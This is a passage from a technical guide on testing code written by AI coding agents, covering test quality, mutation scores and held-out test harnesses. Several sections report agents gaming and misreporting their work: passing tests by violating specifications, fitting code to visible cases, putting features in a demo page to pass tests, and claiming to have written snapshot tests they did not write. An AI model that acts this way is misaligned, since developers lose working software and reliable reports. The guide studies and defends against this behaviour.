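- When these tests pass, commit. Then run the full suite once.
  If it passes too, finish.
- If a test still fails after five repairs, stop and report it.
```

A project whose tests finish in a few seconds doesn't need the map, because the agent can run them all. The order in which the agent writes the test and the fix can be left open, since a developer or a script can check afterwards that the test detects the bug. If the fix consists of uncommitted changes to existing files in `photos/`, these commands do it:

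```
git stash push -- photos/                    # restore the old code
uv run pytest tests/photos/test_delete.py    # should fail
git stash pop                                # bring back the fix
uv run pytest tests/photos/test_delete.py    # should pass
```

A test that passes both with and without a fix doesn't show whether the fix works. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a search that tries several places and ways to fix a bug, and gives no credit to a fix whose test also passes without it. The search solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight separate attempts, and took about half as many steps. Other parts of the search may have contributed to these gains.

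Passing the check doesn't prove that the fix is right. In the Google study, when a patch's test failed on the old code and passed on the new, the fix was correct in 43% to 48% of cases, depending on the order of work, compared with 17% to 18% for all patches. A developer who has time to read only part of a change should therefore read the test first and compare the behavior it checks for with the request.

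## How well agents test their own code

When an agent builds something new, there are no existing tests, so it has to write its own from the specification. Agents do this readily, and most of their tests are correct. But the tests often miss faults because they try too few kinds of input or barely check the output. In one large experiment, naming a testing technique in the prompt did little to fix this. Newer models seem to use the techniques better, but it's still safer to tell an agent which inputs to try and how to recognize a correct result.

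### Luu's Zstd experiment

For *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* (2026), the software engineer Dan Luu had agents write a complete Rust decoder for Zstd, a widely used compression format. The agents ran in Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. As in an earlier comparison of programming languages, Luu gave them the public standard and its published corrections, but no internet access or tests, and then judged each decoder with hidden tests.

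Luu used 26 versions of the prompt. One didn't mention testing. Most of the others named a testing technique, a testing library or a proof tool, and one just included the line "Make no mistakes". In four more conditions, the agent had a skill with advice on testing. Luu ran each of the 30 conditions 80 times at medium effort and 80 times at a higher setting, which makes the model reason more, for about 4,800 runs in all.

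Four of the techniques come up repeatedly in this section:

- **Property-based testing** checks a rule that should hold for every valid input, using inputs that a library generates. For Zstd, compressing any data and then decompressing it should return the original.
- **Fuzz testing** feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, or damaged versions of valid ones, and usually looks for crashes. A fuzzer might change a few bytes in a Zstd file and check that the decoder reports an error instead of crashing.
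- **Differential testing** gives the same input to two programs that should agree and compares their outputs. A new Zstd decoder should produce exactly the same data as the official one.
- **Mutation testing** plants small faults in a program, one at a time, to find out whether any test fails. If a Zstd decoder still passes every test after someone reverses the order of two steps, the tests are too weak.

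On average, 63% of the decoders passed every hidden test at medium effort, at about $3.50 per run, and 77% did at the higher effort, at about $5.50 per run. Agents with no testing instruction did well above average, ranking ninth of Luu's 30 conditions. One of the eight conditions above them was "Make no mistakes", whose runs looked no different from theirs. Test-driven development ranked seventh from the bottom, which is consistent with TDAD's finding that test-first instructions didn't raise the number of tasks solved.

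Much of the ranking is probably noise. If a condition's true success rate is 63%, its result over 80 runs will fall between about 52% and 74% in 95% of cases. Among 30 equally good conditions, the best would typically score about 11 points above the average and the worst about 11 points below it. The scale of Luu's chart, which shows both effort levels, runs only from 55% to 85%, so chance alone could produce most of the differences. The experiment is evidence against a very large benefit, because a technique that raised the success rate from 63% to 90% would have stood out.

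### What the agents did with the techniques

Luu reports that in these runs the agents mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway, and made only superficial use of whatever the prompt had named.

| Told to use | What agents did in 160 runs |
|---|---|
| Fuzz testing | Mostly sent random bytes, which the decoder rejected at once. Only 10 runs generated random inputs with the right structure, and about half of those found real bugs. |
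| QuickCheck, a library for property-based testing | Checked a single property in 63 runs, and often used fully random inputs. |
| Differential testing | Tried some form of it in 135 runs but never wrote two full decoders. Often wrote the same code twice, with the same bug in both. |
| Mutation testing | Mostly wrote ordinary tests and rarely planted faults in any systematic way. |
| Test-driven development | Wrote twice as many tests, but often left out the hard cases. |

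The ordinary tests often couldn't detect when a decoder joined data in the wrong order, and naming a technique didn't fix this. Zstd can split compressed data into four streams, which the decoder has to decode and join in the right order. If a test's streams decode to AAAA, BBBB, CCCC and DDDD, a decoder that swaps the middle two produces AAAACCCCBBBBDDDD, and the test fails. But agents often made all four streams identical, so every order gave the same output and the test couldn't reveal a swap.

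The compressed data includes a small table of stream lengths. A test can also miss a decoder that mixes up the entries, because the decoder will still work if all the lengths are the same. A good test therefore needs four streams that differ in both content and length.

A Zstd decoder also has to read some data backwards, from the last bit to the first. In one run, an agent predicted that this would be a likely source of bugs. It worked out the rule separately and audited its code, but the decoder still got the order wrong. The agent's test didn't catch the error because it used a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions.

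Some faults appear only above a certain size. Zstd stores one kind of large count like this:

```
count = byte1 + (byte2 << 8) + 0x7F00
```

The expression `byte2 << 8` multiplies the second byte by 256, and `0x7F00` is 32,512. Many agents replaced the last plus sign with `|`, which combines the bits of two numbers without carrying. The two versions often agree:

| byte1 | byte2 | Correct count | Count with `\|` |
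|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 32,517 | 32,517 |
| 5 | 1 | 32,773 | 32,517 |

A test can reveal this mistake only if its input has a count of at least 32,768. Random bytes almost never form a valid file with a count that large. Some agents used a solver, a program that checks logical and arithmetic statements, to prove facts about this calculation, but then wrote the wrong version in the decoder.

Agents asked to use Rust's built-in test framework wrote twice as many tests at medium effort as agents given no instruction, but their decoders were no better. Agents told to use Verus, a proof tool, tested the four streams in 89 of 160 runs, the same number as agents given no instruction. But the Verus agents' decoders failed the hidden tests of that feature much more often, because more of the agents' own tests used identical streams or expected the wrong output.

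The ready-made skills didn't help either. The official skill for Hegel, a library for property-based testing, loads more than 20,000 tokens. It raised the cost by 26% at medium effort and 41% at the higher setting, and the results were slightly worse than from naming Hegel alone. Agents opened another skill, from the security company Trail of Bits, in only 108 of 160 runs.

The highest-scoring condition was a skill of five short instructions that Luu wrote in about two minutes. In it, Luu tells the agent to list likely mistakes before it starts, to find an input for each one that gives different results in the right and wrong versions, and to use random inputs that reach interesting parts of the program. This is good advice for all the mistakes above, but ranking first among 30 noisy scores is weak evidence for it. The agent with the palindrome also had this skill, and agents almost never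 followed its instruction to recheck risky parts in a fresh context.

### A stronger model and harder tasks

*Test and verification technique effectiveness with GPT-6 Astra* repeats the experiment with a newer model. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra passed every hidden Zstd test in over 99% of runs, for about a dollar per run, so the task is now too easy to show whether a technique helps. But Astra used the techniques more effectively. For example, when the prompt asked for fuzz testing, it generated structured inputs that reached more of the decoder and found some bugs that were far from trivial.

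Luu then tried two harder tasks. One was to implement IMAP, the protocol email programs use to read messages on a server. As before, agents worked from the protocol's standard, with 80 runs per condition. The task had been too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents using Astra with no testing instruction again did well, and the conditions that did somewhat better also cost more.

The other task was to rebuild Pandoc, a program that converts documents between many formats. No condition produced a fully correct program, even after about 14 rounds of work, so Luu compared the share of tests passed. On this task, agents in many conditions did better than agents given no instruction. With several property-based testing libraries, agents finally wrote the kind of tests that users of those libraries hope for. Differential testing had come third from the bottom with Sol, but with Astra it led agents to study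 the tests and the program's rules more carefully.

Test-driven development again did poorly. The many small tests it produces don't explain this on their own, because some other conditions also produced many small tests and did well. Yossi Kreinin, a programmer whose comments Luu published, suggests that someone who writes tests before the code knows less about which cases will be hard. That fits the tests with four identical streams, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

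The Pandoc results need even more caution than the Zstd ones. They cost about $90,000 at list prices but include only 25 runs per condition. Luu compares every technique with the same 25 runs without an instruction, so if those runs were unlucky, many techniques would seem to help. Small changes to a prompt's wording or even capitalization can also change the results, and Luu tried only one wording of each prompt. The ranking might also differ on other tasks, or on this one after more rounds. Luu thinks answering these questions properly would take at least 100 times as many runs, which would cost about $9 million at the same prices.

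Together, the two experiments suggest that how much naming a technique helps depends on the model. Developers who gave up on it with an older model may find it worth trying again with a newer one.

### Measuring tests by the faults they catch

Luu's hidden tests judged the decoders, so they measured the agents' own tests only indirectly. Mutation testing provides a direct measure. The *mutation score* is the share of planted faults that make at least one test fail:

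```
                   planted faults that make a test fail
mutation score  =  ------------------------------------
                            all planted faults
```

Suppose a developer writes one test for each of the photo app's three original acceptance criteria: the longer side of a large photo becomes 1024 pixels, the app refuses a 12 MB file, and Ben can't delete Ana's photo. The developer then plants four faults in the app. The last column also includes the two more precise tests, which check the exact dimensions and the exact size limit.

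| Planted fault | Three original tests | With the two sharper tests |
|---|---|---|
| The app crops large photos to a square | Missed | Caught |
| The app counts 10 MB as 10,485,760 bytes | Missed | Caught |
| The app enlarges small photos | Missed | Missed |
| The app lets anyone delete a photo | Caught | Caught |
| **Mutation score** | 1/4 = 25% | 3/4 = 75% |

A test with a 600 × 400 pixel photo would catch the remaining fault. All three original tests are correct, and the working app passes them, but they miss most of the faults.

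Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, found the same pattern in agents' tests for 165 open-source command-line programs. They prepared each program as follows:

1. They started with the program and a large set of reference tests, typically several hundred.
2. Codex wrote a detailed specification of everything those tests check. The researchers had agents build programs and tests from it, and revised it until it caused fewer than 5% of the failures in the agents' tests. The median specification has about 5,600 words.
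3. Codex planted faults in copies of the program, an average of 74 per program. Each fault breaks one requirement, and the researchers kept only faults that made the intended reference test fail.

An agent then received the specification, but not the program, and wrote a complete set of tests. A test counts as *valid* if the original program passes it. Invalid tests don't count towards the mutation score, because a test that always fails would otherwise seem to catch every fault. In a separate task, the agent built the program from the same specification, and the researchers ran the reference tests on the result.

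| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |
| Average | 88% | 38% | 82% |

Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents can build software they can't verify. The agents' tests are clearly weaker than they look, but the last two columns measure different things. A program can pass many reference tests by getting ordinary behavior right, but the planted faults are deliberately narrow, and 73% of them cause only one reference test to fail. The reference tests score 100% because the researchers discarded any fault that the intended test missed. No human testers attempted the task, so it is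 unclear whether a score of 55% is good by human standards.

The missed faults still matter because the programs that agents build have many faults. The median program has 679 reference tests, so an agent's program that passes 92% of them still fails about 54. The agent will learn of those failures only if its own tests catch them.

The researchers' examples show two weaknesses. One is that tests leave out combinations of inputs. The specification for ast-grep, a program that searches code for a pattern, says that the search command accepts several files. One planted fault made the command ignore the second file. Sol missed the fault because it had tested the command with only one file, while Opus had tested it with two.

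The other weakness is a check so loose that wrong output passes. The same program can generate a script that autocompletes its commands in the Elvish shell. A planted fault made it generate the script for Zsh instead. Opus's test requested the Elvish script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the Zsh script passed.

Access to the correct outputs barely helped Sol choose better tests. When the researchers also let it run the original program, its share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%.

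Raising Sol's reasoning effort from its lowest setting to its highest increased its score from 31.3% to 46.5%, and the cost per program from $0.45 to about $2.40. Opus, which scored best, wrote nearly as many tests as the reference sets contained, while Sol at its default effort wrote about a fifth as many. The combined tests from Opus, Sol and Gemini caught 59% of the faults, only slightly more than the 54% caught by Opus's tests alone.

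A detailed specification made the largest difference. For 30 of the programs, Sol wrote tests from the specification and also from the developers' own documentation. Its mutation score was 25.5% with the specification and 4.0% with the documentation. Part of this gap is due to the study's design, because the planted faults and the specification both come from the reference tests, and the documentation may never mention the behavior that a fault breaks. But an agent can't test a requirement that nobody has written down, so the result is still a good argument for detailed specifications.

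### High coverage with undetected faults

Developers often judge tests by their *coverage*, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Coverage is easy to measure, and a line that no test runs is untested. But a test can run a line without checking what it does. The three original tests for the photo app could run every line of the resizing code and still miss the cropped photos. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) points out that in one common style of testing, a test can pass even when all its steps are empty.

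*SpecEngineeringBench* (Zhang, 2026) measured both the coverage and the fault detection of agents' tests. Seven agents received the requirements for software from 78 Python repositories that contained several known faults, but were not told where to look. About 91% of their tests passed on the corrected code, and the tests covered 80% of the relevant lines. But only 26% were fail-to-pass tests, which expose a fault by failing on the faulty code and passing on the corrected code. The ideal figure is below 100%, because a good set of tests also checks things that already work. Still, a developer who looked only at coverage would have been far too confident in these tests.

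Zhang also asked the agents to locate the faults. They named 78% of the faulty files but only 51% of the faulty functions. Writing their own tests, rather than relying only on the existing ones, raised these figures by about five and three percentage points respectively, so the tests helped somewhat even in finding unknown faults.

Agents compare better with human testers than these results suggest. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) found that tests written by Claude, Cursor and Codex covered about 93% of the lines, compared with 81% for human-written tests. The agents' tests also covered 86% to 94% of the edge cases the study defined, compared with 49% for the human-written tests. Agents' tests may therefore be better than those in many ordinary projects but still too weak to be the only check on an agent's code.

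In the same study, Claude wrote an average of 152 tests and Codex 32, but their coverage was almost identical. This shows that a coverage target gives an agent little guidance on what tests to write. Codex's tests caught about three times as many planted faults per line of test code, so a developer would need much less time to review them for the same benefit.

### What to tell the agent

Instructions for testing should cover three things: which inputs to try, which properties the output must have, and which program, if any, can supply the right answers. For the Zstd decoder, they could be:

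```
Test the decoder as follows.

Inputs: Generate valid Zstd files, not random bytes. Include files
  with four streams that differ in content and length, data that is
  not a palindrome, and blocks with a count of 32,768 or more.
Properties: Inserting a section that decoders must skip does not
  change the output. A file that ends too early causes an error.
Reference program: For every valid file, the output must be
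  identical to the output of `zstd -d`.
Check the tests: Make each of these changes to the decoder, one at a
  time: swap two streams, read a stream forwards, replace `+` with
  `|` in the count. At least one test must fail each time. Undo the
  change, then tell me which test failed.
```

The last part is a small mutation test, which is worth asking for explicitly because agents seldom do one themselves. Even Opus tried to plant faults for only 33 of the 165 programs in TestSuiteBench. A developer can also choose where to plant faults by asking the agent where subtle bugs are likely, since Luu found that agents are quite good at identifying risky parts of a program, but worse at finding inputs that would expose a mistake there.

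With a reference program, an agent can test thousands of inputs without working out each expected output, but it still has to choose the inputs well, as Sol's results with the original program show. The reference program should also be independent of the new code, because if an agent writes both in one session, they may share a bug, as they often did in Luu's experiment.

Most new software has no reference program, so its tests must rely more on properties. These should come from the specification where possible, because a property taken from the code may treat a bug as correct behavior. *Spec-Driven PBT* (2026) compared the two approaches on 25 applications. The agent that worked from the specification wrote fewer than half as many tests as the agent that worked from the code, but 34% of its tests exposed a possible bug, compared with 13% of the other agent's. In total, it found only moderately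 more bugs, and each agent found some that the other missed. *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026) likewise found that a test-writing agent detected more real bugs when given a description of how the code should behave.

The photo app's revised requirement R2, on resizing, can become a property-based test with Python's Hypothesis library:

```python
from hypothesis import example, given, settings, strategies as st

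side = st.integers(min_value=1, max_value=3000)

@settings(deadline=None)
@given(width=side, height=side)
@example(width=600, height=400)
@example(width=1024, height=1024)
@example(width=1025, height=700)
def test_resizing(width, height):
    photo = make_jpeg(width=width, height=height)
    saved = upload(photo, user="ana").photo
    longest = max(width, height)
    scale = min(1, 1024 / longest)
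    assert max(saved.size) == min(1024, longest)
    assert abs(saved.size[0] - width * scale) < 1
    assert abs(saved.size[1] - height * scale) < 1
```

Hypothesis tries the three listed sizes and then generates 100 more by default. The first `assert` checks the longer side. The other two allow for rounding but fail if the app squashes or crops a photo. When a test fails, Hypothesis looks for a simpler input that also fails, which makes the bug easier to understand. Luu saw the same feature help agents a few times in proptest, a similar library for Rust.

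This test could also reveal a gap in the specification. If a photo is 3000 pixels wide and one pixel high, its height after shrinking is about a third of a pixel before rounding. An app that rounds to the nearest whole number would try to create an image with a height of zero. The developer can then decide whether to require a minimum height of one pixel or reject such photos.

Tests can also be too strict. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), agents wrote checks for one requirement at a time and received credit only if the checks accepted programs that met the requirement in different ways. The checks caught between 65% and 82% of the violations, but also wrongly rejected between 15% and 27% of the correct programs. The photo test would also reject correct programs if it required one particular way of rounding, which the specification doesn't mention. When a test fails, the agent should find the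 sentence in the specification that the program violates before changing the code. If there is no such sentence, the test may be wrong.

Once a generated test finds a real bug, the agent should fix it before generating many more inputs. An engineer who fuzzed compilers for the newsletter SemiAnalysis found that a fuzzer can get stuck triggering the same bug in new ways.

The developer should also read the properties, even if the agent drafted them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) notes that an agent that has misunderstood a requirement builds the same mistake into its tests. Generating more inputs won't reveal that mistake. In many failed sessions, the agent had seen evidence of the fault and explained it away.

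Finally, an agent may not use the technique it was asked to use, so this is worth checking. Jamie Brandon, another programmer Luu consulted, asked several models for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved copy. The agents reported that they had written them but had written ordinary tests instead. On another project, Brandon got good tests after moving them into a separate package and adding a rule to AGENTS.md that agents must keep tests there and not change the program's public interface. Luu has similarly found that agents do poor work from a one-line instruction, but that adding a few sentences after looking at the first attempt often helps a lot. Luu also finds that agents can usually extend a sound set of tests once someone has set it up.

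## Tests the agent sees and tests held back

Tests help an agent while it works and give the developer evidence that the result is right, but the same tests can't do both well for long. *Visible tests* are tests the agent can run while it works. *Held-out tests* are tests the developer keeps from the agent and uses only to judge the result. Once an agent has revised its code until every visible test passes, those passes are weak evidence about anything else the code should do.

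Passing a test suite is much weaker evidence that a program works if the agent can keep submitting versions until one passes, even if it never reads the tests. Suppose a program gives the wrong output for 10% of inputs, and a test suite tries 20 random inputs. The program passes all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9^20), so a pass is fairly good evidence that a program is better than that. But suppose an agent submits up to ten versions to the same suite, each wrong on a different 10% of inputs, and stops as soon as one passes. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.9^20)^10, or about 73%.

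### Features that work alone and fail together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much visible tests can overstate the quality of a program. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. For each task, the agent received a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which check one feature. The held-out tests, an average of 93 per task, check the same features in combination. The reference version passes both sets, and the researchers designed the held-out tests to add no requirements beyond the specification.

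Their measure is a simple difference:

```
gap = % of visible tests passed − % of held-out tests passed
```

A program that passes 100% of the visible tests and 55% of the held-out tests has a gap of 45 points.

One task is to build a database that answers queries in the language SQL. The visible tests check separately that `JOIN` links two tables, that `GROUP BY` collects rows into groups, and that `HAVING` keeps only the groups that meet a condition. A held-out test might need all three, as in this query for departments with more than ten employees:

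```sql
SELECT departments.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees
JOIN departments ON employees.department_id = departments.id
GROUP BY departments.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 10;
```

Agents often wrote separate code for each SQL keyword. Each piece passed its own tests, but the code for `GROUP BY` couldn't find columns that `JOIN` had brought in from the second table, so a query that used both failed. One such database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out tests.

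Over about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, weak and strong models alike scored near the ceiling on visible tests, but their held-out scores differed widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference version. Zhao and colleagues report a worst-case gap of 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is still a poor predictor of the gap for any single project, because the trend accounts for only 21% of the variation (R² = 0.21).

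Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. The best models in the study, such as Claude Opus 4.6, are now well behind the leaders, so today's best models probably have smaller gaps. Giving the agent more rounds to improve its program did not remove the gap, and in several set-ups the worst gaps grew. The researchers tried three ways of organizing these rounds, two of which favor versions that score well on the visible tests. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three methods.

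Letting the agent see some combined tests as well did not reliably narrow the gap. On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but this task has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement amounts to about three of them. On a C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't build the combined behavior even when they could see tests for it.

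### Is the gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap". *Reward hacking* is a term from reinforcement learning for when a system raises its score without achieving the goal the score stands for. But much of the gap may come from agents failing to make the parts of a program work together, rather than from evasion.

Combined tests are harder than tests of single features, so ordinary bugs alone can produce a gap between visible and held-back test scores. If four features pass their visible tests but each works on only 90% of other inputs, a test that needs all four passes about 66% of the time, provided the bugs are independent. That is a 34-point gap without any gaming of the tests. An agent that had never seen the visible tests could have a similar gap. The experiment has no condition without visible tests, so it can't show how much of the gap comes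 from letting the agent see them.

The researchers' inspection of the programs supports this conclusion. Deliberate exploits were rare, and far more programs had features that didn't work together or missed unusual cases. The researchers write that the SQL failure "is not the agent deliberately reward hacking".

SpecBench also found a gap in a C compiler that had not been developed against its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the compiler under human supervision, using a different suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Most of the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one with a `break` statement outside any loop. The development suite contained only valid programs. The 14.5-point gap probably understates the compiler's weakness, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came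 from the development suite, which the compiler had already passed in full. If it passed those 150 again, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

Some evasion is deliberate. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found in *ImpossibleBench* that leading models of the time often passed tests that a program could pass only by violating the specification.

An agent can also pass correct tests without delivering what the developer asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub Copilot rebuild a data table as a reusable library for the web framework Angular, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. Their 222 tests operated the table through a demo page. In the six runs where the agent had no access to the tests, it wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. In 12 other runs, the agent could run the tests and see their names and results,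 but not their code. Eleven of these runs passed at least 221 tests. But in seven of the 12, the demo page contained some of the behavior, such as sorting, while the library's version was missing or unused. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the scores didn't change.

These causes need different remedies. Protecting the test files prevents some deliberate evasion but won't make separate features work together. Held-out tests can reveal either problem if they use the software as its users would. In Ma and colleagues' case, that means writing a new page that imports the library.

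### Tests reused during repair

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, November 2026), an audit of 33 studies, examines what test results can establish about bug fixes. It counts a test as visible if the test's result influenced which fix the system submitted, even if the system never saw the test's code. Fixes that can pass the available tests but fail independent ones are a problem older than coding agents, and one study in the audit found them among fixes written by novice programmers.

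The audit's most direct evidence on reuse comes from *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025). For each of 449 bugs, a model wrote a fix and a test based on the bug report. If the fix failed the test, the model could revise either one for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's held-out tests.

| Model | Stage | Fixes that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the held-out tests |
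|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First fix | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | With revised fixes | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | First fix | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | With revised fixes | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The increases look small because the second row for each model also includes all the fixes that passed at first. Revision added 22 passing fixes for each model, but most of these were wrong, as 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the held-out tests. Reusing the tests is one possible reason, but these were also bugs where the first attempt had failed, and some of the generated tests may have been wrong. Revision still helped a little overall, and Claude fixed a net five more bugs.

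In one Django bug, admin pages showed a stored value as `{'foo': 'bar'}` instead of `{"foo": "bar"}`, the correct JSON form. The generated test covered only that value. The revised fix passed, but it showed the placeholder for an empty value when data couldn't be converted to JSON. The developers' test includes such data and requires Django to display it.

Even when the models couldn't see the generated test's code and learned only whether the test had passed, 8 of Claude's 14 newly passing fixes and 11 of GPT-4o's 16 failed the held-out tests. Both models are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents, but the effect of choosing among versions by their test results doesn't depend on the model.

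More rounds of feedback also can't fix a fault that no visible test detects. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), 5.6% to 18.8% of the programs that passed all visible checks failed hidden ones. In one set-up, all 55 programs passed the visible checks on the first attempt, so the model revised none of them, although five were faulty.

### Agents that build agents

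*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents in 25 tasks. One task, for example, was an agent that translates scientific PDFs. In 20 of the tasks, the coding agent could test its work on two visible cases. The researchers then froze the resulting agent and ran it on six held-out cases. Of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 11 ended with at least 90 points out of 100 on the visible cases. Those 11 averaged 9.9 points on the held-out cases.

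This large drop has several causes. The held-out cases deliberately include requirements that the two examples leave out. Many of the delivered agents also didn't work. Across all the from-scratch builds, 58% of the held-out runs that the researchers traced produced no valid result, usually because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

The five remaining commissions give cleaner evidence because their visible and held-out cases came from the same pool. The coding agent had to improve an agent that already worked. On average, the version with the highest visible score in each run gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. Some of the difference is luck, since choosing by visible score favors versions that happened to do well on those cases. But the researchers also found code fitted to the visible cases in 14 of the 25 runs.

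The program that scores best on the data an agent sees can do worse than another program on held-out data. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports an error score, where zero is perfect, for programs that agents improved on one set of data. One Codex run had an error of 0.0075 on that set and 0.0869 on held-out data. One Claude run had a much higher error on the first set, 0.0441, but a slightly lower error on the held-out data, 0.0796.

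Showing the agent some tests can still help. Wang and colleagues also varied the number of visible cases on two of the from-scratch tasks. Going from none to two raised the average held-out score by 34 points on one task and 29 on the other. Going from two to four raised neither average. All of these averages are rough because each condition had only three runs.

### A harness for the photo app

For the photo app's upload feature, the agent gets the feature tests, which check the exact dimensions after resizing, the exact size limit, and that the app refuses when Ben tries to delete Ana's photo. These tests should stay in the repository for later changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 scored 4 to 5 points higher when the tests from earlier requests were left visible. Those tests guarded against regressions and showed the models which names and conventions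 later code should use.

The developer keeps back a test that mixes the features:

```python
def test_mixed_session(rng):
    expected = {}                        # photo ID: (owner, size)
    for _ in range(40):
        user = rng.choice(["ana", "ben"])
        action = rng.choice(["upload", "upload too large", "delete"])
        if action == "upload":
            half = rng.randint(1, 1024)
            image = make_jpeg(width=2048, height=2 * half)
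            photo = upload(image, user=user).photo
            assert photo.id not in expected
            expected[photo.id] = (user, (1024, half))
        elif action == "upload too large":
            extra = rng.randint(1, 1_000_000)
            upload(make_jpeg(n_bytes=10_000_000 + extra), user=user)
        elif expected:
            photo_id = rng.choice(list(expected))
            delete(photo_id, user=user)
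            if expected[photo_id][0] == user:
                del expected[photo_id]
        assert all_photos() == expected
```

Each session starts with an empty app. Ana and Ben take 40 random actions, and `expected` records which photos should exist after each one. The harness supplies `delete`, which sends the request whether or not the app will allow it, and `all_photos`, which lists every photo's owner and dimensions. `rng` is a random number generator that gets a new starting value, or seed, at each evaluation. All the images are 2,048 pixels wide and an even number of pixels high, so shrinking them never involves rounding.

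This test would fail if Ben's upload overwrote Ana's photo, or if a rejected file removed an earlier one. Feature tests that use one photo at a time would miss both faults. Since agents' own tests tend to miss such combinations too, the developer should at least choose which features to combine, even if a separate agent writes the code.

**Developers need to check held-out tests against the specification** so that no test requires something the agent couldn't have known. In requirement R1, the app saves a file "as that user's photo", which could mean that each new photo replaces the last. Before using the test, the developer has to add to the specification that users can keep several photos. In *BackendForge*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) systematically checked tests in this way for a benchmark of web services. Their reviewing agent rejected 113 proposed tests, mostly because the specification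 did not support them. Adding 640 of the tests that passed review to an existing 7,250 still cut the share of tasks that GPT-5.5 fully solved from 55% to 29%.

**Keep the agent from changing the tests.** The feature tests should be read-only, and the held-out tests should be in a separate repository that the agent can't open. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding all tests made agents worse at ordinary tasks, while read-only access preserved their performance. The developer can also restore the originals before judging, on a machine the agent has no access to:

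```
cp -r photo-app candidate
rm -rf candidate/tests
cp -r trusted/tests candidate/tests      # restore the feature tests
cp -r heldout candidate/heldout
cd candidate
uv run pytest tests
for i in $(seq 30); do
  SEED=$RANDOM; echo "seed $SEED"
  SEED=$SEED uv run pytest heldout
done
```

The harness seeds `rng` from `SEED`, and the developer can use the printed value to repeat a failed session. The developer should restore any files that control how the tests run, such as pytest's configuration, in the same way. Running the tests in a separate process that reaches the app only through its web address is safer still. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment in which the PHP interpreter being repaired was also used in checking its own test results.

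Passing all 30 sessions is decent evidence that the program is reliable, because a program that failed one session in ten would pass all 30 only about 4% of the time. But this evidence covers only the kinds of action the sessions contain, and the 4% figure applies only to the first evaluation. If the agent revises its work after a failure and tries again, the calculation with ten versions applies instead.

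**Decide in advance what to reveal after a failure.** Even very little information can help. Guo and colleagues let DeepSeek V4 Pro ask whether its service passed the hidden tests. It learned only the result and whether a failure came while building, starting or testing the service. It solved seven of 56 tasks, compared with two without this help. But the same tests then decided the final score, so by the audit's rule they had become visible, and some of the gain might disappear on new tests. A reasonable rule for the photo app is:

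1. Check that the program broke a stated requirement. If it didn't, correct the specification or the test. This is often hard to settle. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which people inspected 77 fixes that behaved differently from the developers' own. They judged 22 wrong and four right, and could not decide on the other 51.
2. Otherwise, tell the agent which requirement it broke, for example "a rejected upload must not affect saved photos". Leave out the inputs and the expected output.
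3. After the repair, move the failed scenario to the visible tests, where it guards against regressions, and write a different one to replace it. A new seed alone isn't enough, because the agent now knows what kind of scenario to expect.
4. Record how many rounds the agent had and what it learned in each. After three failed rounds, a person should look at the design.
5. Keep a few scenarios for a single run at the very end. If the agent makes further changes because of that run, write new ones before judging it again.

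The agent also needs a way to report a faulty visible test. When Zhong and colleagues let agents do this and stop, GPT-5's pass rate on contradictory tasks fell from 54% to 9%, though Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less.

At least one software company, StrongDM, already works in a similar way. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how the company often keeps its end-to-end scenarios outside the codebase and has a language model judge how many of the results would satisfy a user. No person reviews the code, so StrongDM relies mostly on these scenarios to show that it works. McCarthy gives no figures for how many faults they miss.

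## Checking code against a specification by audit and by proof

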